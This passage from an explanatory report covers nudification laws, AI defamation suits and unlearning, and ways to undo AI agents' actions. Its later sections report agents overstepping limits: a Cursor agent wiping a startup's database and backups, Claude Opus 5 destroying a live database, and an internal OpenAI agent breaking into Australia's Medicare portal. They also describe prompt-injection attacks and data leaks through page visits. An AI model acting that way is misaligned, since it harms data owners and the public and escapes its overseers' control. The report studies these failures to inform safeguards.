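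Their data end in September 2025, almost eight months before platforms had to remove anything under the Act, so they can't show whether the 48-hour rule works. Their findings about the sites are more useful for judging the rule. Site A offers no way to request removal and, as far as the researchers know, ignores both copyright and Take It Down requests. Its hosting records point to Belize, and it uses several domain registrars. Site B seems to remove material on request. 4chan accepts requests, but its posts disappear within days anyway, often before anyone could process a complaint, and other users may have saved the pictures by then.

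In a sample of 1,000 opening posts from 4chan's request board, 86% asked for a deepfake. The posters often described the victims as their girlfriends, wives, colleagues or classmates. Few of these women are likely to read the board, so most will probably never complain.

### Banning the tools

Until recently, EU law did little to stop the apps that make these images. The Digital Services Act covers Grok because it is part of X, but it doesn't cover a separate app that only generates pictures (Tech Policy Press, *EU Moves to Regulate AI Nudification But Key Challenges Remain*). A ban under the AI Act began to apply on 2 December 2026. It forbids selling or using an AI system that makes realistic images of an identifiable person's intimate parts, or of the person in sexually explicit activities, without explicit consent. A separate clause bans systems that make child sexual abuse material.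 Companies that break either rule face fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*).

The ban covers apps built for undressing people, and also any general image generator whose provider puts it on the market without reasonable measures to prevent such images (Law Society of Ireland, *EU bodies agree ban on ‘nudification’ apps*, 2026). Kitson (2026), in *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect*, gives safe prompt design and abuse detection as examples of these measures. Providers can't easily check whether the person in a photograph has consented, so most will probably refuse all such requests. This would inconvenience some adults who want to edit their own pictures, but perhaps not many, because users in the Grok study said the picture was of themselves in only 57 of the 1,526 confirmed conversations.

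Minnesota tried something similar in the United States. Its law, in force from 1 August 2026, forbids companies from letting users generate realistic images of an identifiable person that show an intimate body part not visible in the original photograph. Penalties go up to $500,000, and victims can sue. The state senate passed it unanimously, and only one member of the house didn't support it, according to Bot Mutiny's *Appeals Court Pauses Minnesota's AI Nudification Ban as xAI Appeals* (2026).

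xAI sued days before the law took effect, calling it an "overbroad, content-based ban on free speech". A law is overbroad in this sense if it forbids a substantial amount of lawful expression along with the harmful kind. On 4 September a federal judge refused to block the law during the lawsuit. He thought that xAI had waited too long to complain and would not suffer irreparable harm, and that the public interest strongly favoured the state. He did not discuss whether xAI was likely to win on the constitutional question, according to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*.

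On 2 October a federal appeals court put the law on hold while xAI appeals (Reuters, *US appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring ‘nudified’ photos in XAI lawsuit*, 2026). Its one-sentence order gave no reasons, so neither court has explained whether such a ban is constitutional. The question matters beyond Minnesota because the Take It Down Act doesn't regulate the tools.

Like the Take It Down Act, both bans cover intimate body parts or sexual acts, so many of the bikini and costume pictures that Grok made would probably remain legal. The bans also work best against companies that run their own generator. *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (Ding, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) describes tens of thousands of modified versions of free image models, such as Stable Diffusion, built to produce intimate images. Anyone who downloads one can use it at home without any company seeing the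 request. The paper counts 11 kinds of technology that help these images spread, including search engines, app stores and payment companies, and governments could put pressure on any of them. The closure of MrDeepfakes shows that a supplier can shut down a site, but that the site's users can go elsewhere.

### What a victim can expect

For a woman whose fake nude appears on a large platform, the 48-hour rule should be a real improvement on what X offered in 2024. If the platform obeys, an employer who looks her up next year won't find the image there. Removal will do much less to stop people from seeing it in the first days. The earlier estimates for fast-moving posts on Twitter suggest removal 48 hours after posting avoids only about 12% to 26% of the harm, and the Act's 48 hours don't start until she reports the image. She also can't recover copies that people have downloaded. If the image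 is in a private group or on a site like Site A, the rule may not help her at all.

Takedown is therefore a poor substitute for controls on a generator that a company runs. If the company lets its chatbot make nude images of strangers and waits for complaints, each victim has to search for images that the company could have blocked. Blocking them takes very little away from other users, since hardly anyone has a good reason to make a realistic nude of an identifiable person without consent.

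Platforms will still need to handle complaints quickly, because controls on commercial generators don't reach downloaded models. When someone makes an image on his own computer, the first company that can stop it is usually the one that hosts it. That company could check uploads for sexual images, but many sites allow consensual pornography. The picture alone may not show whether the woman agreed, and often only she can tell the site.

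## Can false statements about real people be corrected on complaint?

A false accusation looks easier to correct than a sexual deepfake. The accusation includes the victim's name, and a stranger can usually check it against court records. A retraction can repair some of the damage to the victim's reputation. The company that produced the statement also runs the system, so the victim doesn't have to chase copies across dozens of websites.

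James Keene's dispute with Google suggests that correcting false statements on complaint isn't simple. Keene, an American author and television producer, pleaded guilty to a drug conspiracy in 1997 and was sentenced to ten years. In prison he helped the FBI gather evidence against Larry Hall, a suspected serial killer, and a court later expunged his conviction. According to Reason's *Federal Court Allows Libel-by-AI Claim* (2026), people who searched for Keene's net worth in May 2025 read in an AI Overview, the summary that Google's AI writes above its search results, that he was serving life without parole for murdering three women. Keene says he complained three times and that Google apologised each time.

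He now alleges that the falsehoods came back. Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026) describes his new complaint, filed in October. According to the complaint, an Overview in June 2026 again stated that he was serving a life sentence in Butner, North Carolina, in almost the same words as one from June 2025, and later Overviews called him a "successful drug/gun dealer" and a "former drug-dealing kingpin". No court has yet decided whether these allegations are true. If they are, Google acknowledged the error and still didn't get rid of it.

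### What a company can change after a complaint

The bluntest remedy is to stop the system from writing the person's name. In late November 2024, users noticed that ChatGPT stopped with an error message whenever it was about to write "David Mayer". Ars Technica's *Certain names make ChatGPT grind to a halt, and we know why* (2024) listed several other names with the same effect, including Jonathan Turley, a law professor whom ChatGPT had falsely linked to sexual harassment, and Brian Hood, an Australian mayor. Hood had threatened to sue in 2023 because ChatGPT said he had gone to prison for bribery that he had actually helped expose. OpenAI removed the block on Mayer's name, which it said one of its tools had flagged by mistake.

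A name filter blocks the accusation in any wording, as long as the answer contains the name. But a question about "the mayor" of Hood's town could still produce the bribery story. The filter also blocks every true statement that names that person or anyone else with the same name, and Ars Technica reported that someone could hide a blocked name in an image to stop ChatGPT from processing the image. CJR, the journalism magazine, describes a lawsuit by Jeffery Battle, a technologist whom Microsoft's Bing confused with Jeffrey Battle, a convicted terrorist. Blocking both spellings would protect the technologist but also hide accurate information about the terrorist.

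A company can instead block one claim about one person, but this might stop few of the false statements about them. Adams lists all 22 outputs in Robert Starbuck's lawsuit against Google. Blocking the claim that he took part in the Capitol riot would have stopped four of them. Nine others accuse him of various kinds of sexual misconduct, and the remaining nine range from stalking to pretending to have served in the military. Google could block any mention of crime near his name, but then users couldn't learn about the man who, according to Starbuck, was recently arrested for threatening to kill him.

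Keene's case is harder still, because part of the story is true. He was sentenced to ten years for a drug conspiracy, but he says a September 2026 Overview falsely added weapons to it. A filter that matches words can't reliably separate the true part from the part he disputes. A second AI model could catch more rewordings by comparing each answer with a corrected account of his life, but it would have the costs and error rates of other output filters.

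Correcting the source works well if the source is wrong. Many AI search tools retrieve and summarise web pages, so a corrected page can improve every later answer that uses it. In these disputes, though, the pages were mostly right. Keene says the Wikipedia article that Google cited didn't contain the false statements. Wolf River Electric, a solar company in Minnesota, sued Google over an Overview saying that the state's attorney general had sued the company for deceptive sales practices. The company's *Summons* (2025) says that none of the four sources Google cited reports such a lawsuit. Two were about a real case against other solar companies and never mentioned Wolf River. The error arose when the AI combined the pages, so there was nothing on them to correct.

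Such a company could publish a page saying that the attorney general has never sued it, and hope that the AI retrieves it. Some evidence supports this approach. *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (Cohen, Biran and colleagues, 2023) changed single facts inside models and checked whether related answers changed too. For instance, a model edited to say Keene is free should also stop naming his prison. The editing methods often failed this test, and giving the model the new fact along with the question worked better.

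Retraining on correct answers can therefore fix the answer in the complaint without fixing others that depend on the same fact. The correction may also disappear when the company replaces the model. Starbuck first complained about Bard, a chatbot that Google merged into Gemini two months later. Unless a company keeps a list of past complaints and tests every new model on them, the victim has to complain again.

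### Can a model forget?

*Unlearning* is further training meant to make a model behave as if it had never seen certain material. Retraining the whole model without that material would be more reliable, but far too expensive to do for each complaint.

In *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) tested whether the information was really gone by compressing the models after unlearning. This kind of compression stores a model's internal numbers less precisely, and companies often use it to save money. When the unlearning methods were designed to protect the model's other abilities, the models had an average of 21% of the knowledge they were supposed to lose before compression was applied, and 83% afterward. Unlearning changes the numbers so slightly that rounding can undo it. For example, if it moves a value from 0.523 to 0.518, both round to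 0.5.

Deeb and Roger (2024) used a different test in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* They retrained models on some of the removed facts, then asked about others that couldn't be guessed from the first set. The models recovered 88% of their original accuracy, so most of the information had been hidden rather than erased. Newer methods may do better, and people who use a chatbot hosted by its company can't compress or retrain it. But anyone can do both to a model they have downloaded, and the company may accidentally bring the falsehood back when it compresses or retrains the model itself.

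A more basic problem with unlearning as a remedy for libel is that the false claim may not be in the training data. No newspaper had reported that Arve Hjalmar Holmen, the Norwegian in the earlier example, murdered his sons. The model probably put the story together from patterns in other crime reports. In Keene's case, the Overviews probably confused him with Hall, who really is serving a life sentence. Removing the material behind that mistake would also remove true facts about Hall.

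Companies also can't easily tell whether these repairs have worked. Suppose a company asks its chatbot about a complainant in 100 different ways and gets no false answers. The true error rate could still be as high as 3%, because an error that common has about a 5% chance of not appearing in 100 tries. If 1,000 people a month ask about him, 30 of them might still get a false answer.

### Volokh's notice and blocking

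In *Large Libel Models*, the law professor Eugene Volokh argues that an AI company might be liable if someone tells it about a particular falsehood its software produces and it refuses to act. To meet this duty, companies would need a *notice and blocking* system, loosely similar to the takedown procedure for copyright.

Volokh's argument depends on the rule in American libel law that public figures must prove *actual malice*, which means that the publisher knew the statement was false or recklessly ignored whether it was. Usually, nobody at the company knows what its chatbot says about a given person until someone complains. When Starbuck sued Google, Volokh suggested on his blog that continuing to produce the falsehoods after notice might be enough to show actual malice (The Volokh Conspiracy, 2025). Private people usually have to prove only negligence, and Volokh thinks they might sometimes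 win by showing that a company designed its product carelessly.

Volokh discusses several objections himself. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The First Stab Theory* calls one of them perhaps the strongest argument for protecting AI companies. An AI answer can be a useful first attempt at research that the user then checks, and the threat of lawsuits could deprive people of it. But the argument only works if users do check, and the judge in Keene's case thought that many ordinary people searching for Keene's net worth wouldn't, particularly when the answer cited a source. Another objection is the total cost of liability. The Volokh Conspiracy's *"Large Libel Models" Lawsuits, the Aggregate Costs of Liability* accepts that allowing some claims will bring many more, including bad ones.

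A company also can't always tell whether a complaint is valid, because a fraudster can firmly deny a true report. Blocking is the cheaper response either way, so companies would have a reason to block too much, as with copyright. Limiting the duty to claims that official records can disprove, such as that someone was convicted or sued, would avoid many of these disputes.

It is also unclear whose knowledge counts. RonNell Andersen Jones, a law professor at the University of Utah, told CJR that she expects the law to find some way to impose liability, but sees a challenge in shifting its focus to the mental state of the people who make the AI. A plaintiff suing an organisation has to show that the people responsible for the publication acted with actual malice. Google argued that Starbuck's letters had gone to its lawyers, not to the engineers responsible for the outputs. Adams replied that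 the court couldn't assume, without evidence, that the legal department had no responsibility for them.

Notice and blocking would give companies a strong reason to take complaints seriously. It would not address harm done before the first complaint, and public figures would usually get no compensation for that harm. It also can't require a repair that nobody knows how to make. Google argued that Starbuck should have explained how the company could have fixed the problem. The judge did not require this so early in the case, but a jury may eventually want an explanation.

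### What the courts have decided

Few of these lawsuits have reached a decision on the merits.

| Case | What the AI allegedly said | Latest known stage |
|---|---|---|
| Walters v. OpenAI | He was accused of embezzling from a gun-rights group | OpenAI won in May 2025 |
| Starbuck v. Meta | He took part in the Capitol riot | Settled in August 2025 |
| Starbuck v. Google | He committed sexual assault and other crimes | Judge refused to dismiss it in July 2026 |
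| Wolf River Electric v. Google | The attorney general had sued it | Returned to a Minnesota state court in January 2026 |
| Keene v. Google | He was serving life for murder | Judge let most of it proceed in September 2026 |

OpenAI's victory shows little about what happens after a complaint, because Mark Walters, a radio host, hadn't asked for a correction before suing. ChatGPT made up the accusation against him when a journalist, Fred Riehl, asked it to summarise a legal document. Covington's *Georgia Court Dismisses Defamation Suit Against AI Developer OpenAI* (2025) explains that the court found a reasonable reader in Riehl's position wouldn't have taken the answer as fact. Riehl had seen ChatGPT invent things before, and it had warned him that it couldn't provide what he wanted. He didn't publish the story. The court also found no fault on OpenAI's part and no loss to Walters. Eric Goldman's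 *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination* argues that the case was too weak to offer more than limited lessons, but notes that if disclaimers are enough to defeat liability, such lawsuits have no future.

The two judges who ruled on Google's motions in 2026 were not ready to accept that. Both said they couldn't yet tell which warnings readers had seen. The judge in Keene's case also distinguished a basic web search from asking a chatbot to produce a piece of work, since people who search for a fact expect to get one. Both rulings came before the exchange of evidence, so Google could still win.

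Meta, by contrast, settled Starbuck's case and hired him to advise on political bias in its chatbot, according to *Google is fighting the defamation battle Meta caved on*. That may have been a good result for Starbuck, but few victims are well-known activists whom a company would want as an adviser. The article adds that, as of late 2025, no American court had awarded damages for defamation by a chatbot. Google, which faces a $15 million claim, says Starbuck deliberately misused its tools to get the false answers (Brittain, 2025, *Google asks court to dismiss conservative influencer's AI defamation lawsuit*).

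Wolf River may have the strongest claim, because it can point to lost sales. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Google Missed Key Deadline in Suit Alleging Google's AI Libeled Business* (2026) describes a customer who cancelled a $150,000 contract in March 2025 after reading about the supposed lawsuit, even though the company's head told the customer the story was false. Wolf River estimates its total losses at $110 million to $210 million. It also doesn't seem to be a public figure, so it probably won't have to prove actual malice.

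The company's executives tried Google's own correction tools without success before they sued, according to Deccan Herald's *Who pays when AI is wrong*. Deleting one answer wouldn't have been enough, because five different searches, most of them suggested by Google's autocomplete, produced versions of the same story, according to the court complaint. In one version, the attorney general had sued in April 2022 and the case was still going on. In another, he had sued in March 2024, and a third implied that the company had already settled.

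PPC Land's *Munich court holds Google liable for AI Overviews defamation* reports that the German publishers who sued Google also got an answer that was much the same in substance when they searched again after sending a formal warning. According to UTS (2026), Google relied on the exemption that protects search engines unless they ignore notice of an obvious violation. But the court treated the AI Overviews as Google's own content and ordered it to remove the statements or pay a fine. If that approach survives Google's planned appeal, German victims won't have to show that a company ignored a complaint, and companies will have more reason to check AI summaries before anyone reads them.

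### Complaints about inaccurate personal data

European data protection law avoids some of the difficulties of a libel suit. Besides the accuracy rule that Holmen relied on, it gives people a right to have errors corrected. A complaint to the regulator is free, and the victim doesn't have to prove who read the statement, how it harmed her or what anyone at the company knew.

Noyb tested this right in April 2024, almost a year before it took up Holmen's case. It complained to the Austrian authority on behalf of a public figure whose date of birth ChatGPT kept getting wrong. According to noyb, OpenAI said it couldn't correct the date and could block it only by blocking everything else about him. The available remedy was therefore a name filter, even for a single harmless fact that was easy to check.

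OpenAI has argued that it warns users about mistakes. A task force of European data protection authorities concluded in May 2024 that such warnings help people interpret the answers but aren't enough to satisfy the accuracy rule. But enforcing the rule is slow. The Austrian authority passed the complaint about the wrong birthday to Ireland, where OpenAI has its European base. In March 2025, eleven months after the complaint was filed, the Irish regulator told TechCrunch that it was still working on it.

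### Do readers believe a correction?

Fixing an AI system changes what later users read, but people who have already read the false accusation usually aren't told about the correction, so they have no reason to change their minds. Even when they are told, the accusation may still influence what they think of the person. Psychologists call this the *continued influence effect*.

*Sources of the Continued Influence Effect* (Johnson and Seifert, 1994) reports a classic experiment in which people received a series of messages about a warehouse fire. An early message said a closet held paint and gas cylinders, and a later one said the closet had been empty. Many participants remembered the correction but still mentioned the paint or gas when they explained the fire. They did so less often if the correction came with another explanation for the fire, such as arson.

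Two reviews that pooled such experiments reached different estimates of how much a falsehood still affects people after it is corrected. Both compared people who read a falsehood and its correction with people who never read the falsehood. *A Meta-Analytic Examination of the Continued Influence of Misinformation in the Face of Correction* (Walter and Tukachinsky, 2020) combined 32 studies with 6,527 participants and found a remaining effect of −0.05 as a correlation, equal to about 0.1 standard deviations. *Debunking* (Chan, Jones and colleagues, 2017) combined 52 samples and found a remaining effect of 0.75 to 1.06 standard deviations.

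If an effect of 0.1 applied to opinions of a victim, about 54% of people who had never read the accusation would think better of him than the average reader of the correction does, compared with 50% if there were no effect. The share would be 77% at an effect of 0.75 and about 86% at 1.06. The reviews drew on different experiments, few of which were about accusations against a private individual, so none of these figures should be used to estimate harm.

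Studies about people are also divided. In *Belief Echoes*, Thorson (2016) told participants something damaging about a fictional politician and then corrected it. They accepted the correction but still thought less of him. In *Do False Allegations Persist?*, however, Ecker and Rodricks (2020) found that retracted accusations didn't continue to affect what participants said about a person. Readers may also have money at stake, like the customer who cancelled Wolf River's contract after a direct denial. Someone about to spend $150,000 may go elsewhere even if he thinks the accusation is probably false.

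Walter and Tukachinsky found that corrections work better when they come from the source of the falsehood, and worse after a delay or when people have read the falsehood several times. AI companies could therefore send corrections themselves. A newspaper can't tell who read a particular article, but a chatbot company with logs can often find the accounts that received a false answer. It would have to contact them soon, and the correction would repeat the accusation to some people who had forgotten it or never noticed it. Most people falsely linked to a murder that never happened would probably accept that risk, but the company should ask them first.

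### Private answers and public summaries

Complaints work best when an AI shows the same false claim to many people. Someone is likely to tell the victim, the AI company knows which searches produced the claim, and most of the people who would read it may not have seen it yet. Suppose 3,000 people a month search for a firm, and a false summary drives away one in 50 of them, or 60 customers a month. If the firm discovers the summary after two months and the AI company fixes it a week later, the firm loses about 135 customers over a year instead of 720, so correction avoids 81% of the harm. If the claim returns in different wording half of the time, correction avoids about 41% on average.

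Some losses happen before a false statement can be corrected. Search Engine Journal reports that a false AI Overview linking the musician Ashley MacIsaac to criminal offences no longer appears, but his lawsuit says he had already lost a concert because of it. A small business may not survive two months of cancelled contracts, and damages awarded years later wouldn't bring it back.

Complaints work poorly for correcting false statements in private answers because the victim rarely learns about them. One false answer usually does little harm, particularly if the reader checks it, as Riehl did, but it can do a lot of harm if the reader is an employer or a landlord.

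AI companies should therefore check serious accusations before anyone sees them. They could use the filter suggested earlier for Holmen's case, which withholds an accusation unless a retrieved source supports it, and extend it to companies and lawsuits. Google's system had already retrieved the pages it cited about Wolf River, and comparing them with the summary should have exposed the mistake. The filter would withhold some true accusations because it failed to match them to their sources, but users of a search engine could still open the pages and read them. Complaints can deal with smaller errors, such as a wrong birthday or job title, which do little damage if they are repeated a few times before someone notices.

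## Can harmful actions by AI agents be undone?

AI agents act through software tools, so they change the world directly, for example by editing a file, sending an email or making a payment. A chatbot's false accusation does harm only if somebody reads and believes it, but an agent's mistake takes effect even if nobody is watching. An agent's mistake can also be easier to undo, because a computer can often restore a file exactly as it was, while nobody can do that for a reputation damaged by a false accusation.

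### Which actions can an agent take back?

*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) gives three conditions for undoing an action exactly. Someone must have a full record of the earlier state. The agent or its user must be able to restore that state without anyone else's help. And no outsider can have seen the change or acted on it. An edit to a private document with version history meets all three conditions. A log of the contents of a deleted customer record meets the first, but a user without write access to the database still can't restore the record.

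Waghmare and Sufi sort actions into five classes and suggest a rule for each. The examples here are illustrative:

| Class | Example | Suggested rule |
|---|---|---|
| No effect | Reading a file | Act freely |
| Restorable | Editing a private document with version history | Act, then tell the user |
| Compensable | Making a booking that the user can cancel for a known fee | Ask first, or stay within an agreed budget |
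| Hard to recover | Changing who has access to a system | Ask first every time |
| Irreversible | Emailing confidential data to an outsider | Never act without a person's authorisation |

Similar actions can belong to different classes. A deletion is restorable if the user has a complete, recent backup and irreversible if nobody has a copy. A shop may refund a purchase under a published policy, but recalling a bank transfer depends on the banks and perhaps on the recipient. After a share sale settles, the seller can buy the shares back, but the price may have doubled by then. The sale therefore isn't compensable in Waghmare and Sufi's sense, which requires the cost to be limited and knowable in advance.

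These classes don't measure how bad an action is. An agent that shuts down a hospital's booking system for an hour may do serious harm even if a technician restores every record.

### Acting first and checking afterwards

In *GoEX*, Patil, Zhang and colleagues (2024) made an early case for letting agents act and then checking the results. They argue that people usually find it easier to judge an outcome than to read the code that produces it, though they accept that checking the process may be better for some work, such as an audit report. Their program, also called GoEX, lets the user undo an agent's action where possible and limits the damage the agent can do where it isn't.

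One of GoEx's two ways to undo a database change is *reversal*, in which the language model writes a second command meant to cancel the first. Other people can keep using the database in the meantime, but the second command may be wrong. For example, if an agent marks 500 orders as cancelled, the reverse command might mark them all as active, including 20 that customers had cancelled earlier. GoEx therefore tries both commands on a small artificial copy of the database, but the model writes that copy too and may leave out the orders that would expose the mistake. GoEx also records which undo commands have failed, on the principle that the model may be wrong "at most once" about each, but even one failure may be too many for a company with one customer database.

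In *versioning*, the database treats the change as provisional until the user accepts it. For files, GoEx uses Git, a program that stores successive versions. Versioning gives a guarantee that reversal can't, but it needs more computing power, and other users may have to wait for the database. Versioning is also closer to preventive oversight than to correction, because a provisional change normally doesn't affect anyone else until the user has checked it.

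GoEx can undo deleting an email by saving a copy first, but it can't undo sending one. For irreversible actions like this, it limits what the agent can access. If the user asks the agent to send a message on Slack, a workplace chat service, the agent gets the password for Slack but not for the user's bank. GoEx searches the request for the names of services and provides only the matching passwords. This is a crude test, because a request to "tell Tom on Slack that the bank called" might give the agent both passwords.

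### Undoing a whole task

Most tasks involve several actions, and undoing only the last one may leave unwanted effects from the earlier ones. Later systems borrow a database method from 1987 called the *saga*, which *POLAR* (2026) traces to Garcia-Molina and Salem. A saga gives each step of a long task a *compensating action* that offsets it. If an agent books a flight and a hotel but can't find a hire car, it cancels the hotel and then the flight. The user may have to pay a cancellation fee, so the result isn't quite the same as never having booked.

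In SagaLLM, a system from 2025, a language model writes the compensating actions while planning the task. STRATUS, from 2026, keeps a list of what the agent has done. If a group of changes raises the measured severity, a separate undo agent reverses those changes.

Restoring the agent's own memory is much easier than restoring the outside world. *Revisable by Design* (2026) points out that a designer can always delete the latest part of an agent's working memory, but can only partly restore the outside world. *AgentRewind* (2026) restores both to an earlier checkpoint and keeps notes on the failed attempt so the agent doesn't repeat it. In *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (2026), the agent can request a return to an earlier state when it judges that its approach isn't working.

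Restoring an agent's memory to an earlier state can cause new mistakes if the outside world stays as it is. An agent restored to a point before it paid a bill won't remember the payment and may pay again. Waghmare and Sufi describe ACRFence, a system that keeps a separate record of irreversible actions to restrict such repeats.

Few researchers have built ways to undo AI agents' actions. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of work on agents with lasting memory, found a rollback mechanism of any kind in only 27 of 435 works. Methods for undoing outside effects, such as payments, were rarer still. Tests of recovery are new. *UndoBench* (2026) scores agents' recovery from faults separately from their task performance, but only in simulated software.

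### When undoing destroys someone else's work

Undoing an agent's mistake can also erase changes other people have made since. Waghmare and Sufi tested this with small files and databases. In one experiment, an agent edited a document and a colleague later edited a different paragraph. Restoring the copy saved before the agent's edit erased the colleague's work every time. A *three-way merge*, which compares the original with both later versions, removed only the agent's edit. When both had changed the same line, the merge stopped and left the decision to a person.

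Undoing an agent's work in Git can fail in a similar way. If a colleague saves a new version after the agent does, a command to remove the latest version removes the colleague's and leaves the agent's in place. In another test, the agent created a database table and someone else added a row to it. Deleting the table returned the database to its original state but also deleted the other person's row. A check that only compared the database with its original state would have counted this as a success.

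Whether an action can be undone also depends on the software. Chromium and Firefox restored unsaved text in a simple form when a closed tab was reopened, but Safari did not. None of the three browsers restored text in a more elaborate editor.

Waghmare and Sufi chose these cases to expose weaknesses, so the results don't show how often undo fails in ordinary use. But they show that the chance of a clean reversal falls with time, as more people build on the agent's mistake. An undo function is most useful when someone notices the problem within minutes.

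### Lost databases and a breached Medicare portal

Real incidents suggest that backups are less reliable than they appear. *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database* (Mallett, 2026) reports that in April 2026, an agent in the programming tool Cursor wiped the database of a startup called PocketOS in nine seconds. *The Cursor Agent That Deleted a Startup's Database in 9 Seconds* (Smith, 2026) adds that the agent had come across an access key in the company's code and that it also deleted the backups.

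In July, the AI model Claude Opus 5 destroyed a live database that it had mistaken for a test one. Backups restored only part of the data, according to Antipov (2026), in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»* ("The database is destroyed. I am to blame", quoting the model). Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* describes a finished season lost from a production server, along with months of work. The producers could in principle re-edit the show, but not in time for the broadcast.

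A backup helps only if it is recent, tested and out of the agent's reach. A company has to restrict the agent's access to the backup before anything goes wrong, so even this form of correction depends on some prevention.

People also can't undo an action they don't know about, as the breach of an Australian government website shows. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from documents released to parliament. Early on 19 June 2026, Australian time, an internal OpenAI agent without the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models was researching medical spending. After failing to get non-public data from one agency, it broke into the statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme.

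The agent retrieved both public and non-public files and left a small test file on the server. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had read patients' records or deleted anything.

OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August, after searching records of billions of agent runs. On 10 September, 83 days after the breach, it emailed the public tip inbox of Services Australia, the responsible agency. Staff saw the message almost 36 hours later. The prime minister's office learned of the breach nine days after the email. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese complained that OpenAI had taken "way too long", according to *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’* (Kobie, 2026).

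Services Australia could delete the test file and repair the weakness that let the agent in, and OpenAI could delete its copies of the files, but neither could reverse the disclosure. For almost three months, the agency didn't know it had a weakness to repair. If the files had contained patients' records, the patients would have spent that time unaware they were at risk. OpenAI's records allowed it to discover the breach, which might otherwise have remained unknown.

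### Is prevention the only answer to irreversible harm?

In *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, Nagaraj and Lee (2026) offer a mathematical proof that nothing can substitute for prevention when harm is irreversible. Both work at the US Federal Reserve but are not writing on its behalf.

Their model divides the financial loss from an agent's session into a recoverable part, *R*, and a catastrophic part, *C*, such as a large payment that nobody can recall. A company can spend money on three controls. Review, *c₁*, means detecting and blocking harmful actions. Reversibility, *c₂*, covers undo functions and limits on how far a mistake can spread. Prevention, *c₃*, is the share of catastrophic actions that the company makes impossible, for instance by giving the agent no access to the payment system. The loss that remains is:

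**R · e^(−λ₁c₁ − λ₂c₂) + C · (1 − c₃)**

The *λ*s measure how well review and reversibility work. If either works well enough, the first term shrinks almost to zero, but only prevention reduces the second term.

In Nagaraj and Lee's invented example, the company limits its *expected shortfall*, here the average loss in the worst 1% of sessions, to $2,500. A catastrophe costs at least $50,000 and occurs in roughly 0.6% of sessions under the worst conditions they consider. These sessions all fall within the worst 1%, so the average loss there is at least 0.6 × $50,000, or about $30,000. In their simulation, it is about $148,000, since most catastrophes cost more than the minimum. Without prevention, no amount of review or reversibility can bring the loss down to $2,500.

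The proof is valid, but much of the conclusion is already in the assumptions. The catastrophic term contains neither *c₁* nor *c₂*, so review and reversibility can't affect it. This is true of reversibility by definition, since the harm is irreversible, but whether it is true of review depends on when the review takes place. A reviewer can stop a payment if it needs their approval before it is sent. Nagaraj and Lee list human approval as an example of review for a customer-service agent, although approval before an action would ordinarily be called prevention.

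The paper's own simulation also contradicts the assumption. Its reviewers block 90% of the harmful actions they examine, including catastrophic ones, but they can't examine everything. Review alone leaves about 660 catastrophes per million sessions. With these invented figures, review is useful but insufficient, which is a weaker result than the theorem's.

Nagaraj and Lee acknowledge that review can partly replace prevention if it blocks some catastrophic actions. If it blocks a share *q* of them, the minimum loss falls to 1 − *q* of its previous value. They call the strict result a claim about how a particular system works, "not a universal law". In their example, reviewers who blocked 90% of catastrophic actions would reduce the shortfall from $148,000 to about $14,800, still far above the limit. To meet the limit, they would have to block more than 98%. Making 98% of these actions impossible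 would reduce the shortfall by the same amount as blocking 98% in review, so the shortfall depends on how many catastrophic actions the company stops in time, not on whether it calls the method review or prevention.

The result also depends on how much risk the company accepts. If catastrophes were 60 times rarer, the shortfall would be just under $2,500, and the company could do without prevention even under Nagaraj and Lee's strict assumptions.

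The paper then extends the model to many agents. The theorem for this case again assumes that detection comes only after the irreversible action, but another result doesn't need that assumption. If all the agents use the same underlying model, one flaw can affect them all at once, so adding more agents doesn't spread the risk. Suppose each of 1,000 agents has a 0.1% chance of wiping a database on a given day. If they fail independently, the operator has about one database a day to restore. If they always fail together, it has none on most days, but about once every 1,000 days it has 1,000. It probably won't have enough staff to restore them all then, even though it could restore any one of them.

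### What it costs to ask first

A user who had to approve every action would rarely need to undo one, but would spend much of the time that the agent was supposed to save. Waghmare and Sufi estimated how often different rules would interrupt people. They took recorded benchmark runs of an older model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and counted the points at which each rule would have paused the agent. They also examined 29 attacks in which hidden instructions had led the agent to do something harmful. The first row of the table follows from the number of actions in the recordings:

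| When the agent must ask | Requests per 1,000 harmless tasks | Attacks paused, out of 29 |
|---|---|---|
| Before every action | 7,247 | 29 |
| Before any action that changes something | 1,567 | 18 |
| Before high-severity actions only | 899 | 9 |
| Before changes, and before contacting unapproved destinations once it has read data | 1,575 | 29 |

If each request takes a minute, approving every action takes about 121 hours per 1,000 tasks, compared with 26 hours under the last rule. Frequent requests also encourage people to approve without reading.

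The last rule paused 11 more attacks than the second, for almost no extra work. All 11 involved visits to web pages. An agent can leak confidential data just by opening a page, because the address it requests can carry that data to whoever runs the site. Waghmare and Sufi therefore treat a visit as irreversible if the agent has already read data and the site isn't on an approved list.

These figures come from replaying old runs, so they measure pauses, not harms prevented. A person might have approved some of the attacks. Still, the figures suggest that a well-chosen rule can avoid nearly four in five requests without letting the known attacks through unchecked.

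The natural rule is to let agents take reversible actions freely and require approval for irreversible ones. Waghmare and Sufi labelled 536 tools that connect to agents through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard. They classed 62% as having no effect on the outside world and only 21% as irreversible, so most tools would need no approval under this rule.

### Who decides what is irreversible?

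The rule fails if someone puts an action in the wrong class. Tool makers can add labels such as "read-only" or "destructive", and an agent's software could use them to decide when to ask for approval. Waghmare and Sufi compared these labels with their own classes and found that they differed for 118 of 481 tools. Of the 98 tools they considered irreversible, 14 would have run without approval under the makers' labels. If agents used all 98 equally often and a reviewer refused 90% of the harmful requests, the system would stop only about 77% of harmful irreversible actions (84/98 × 0.9).

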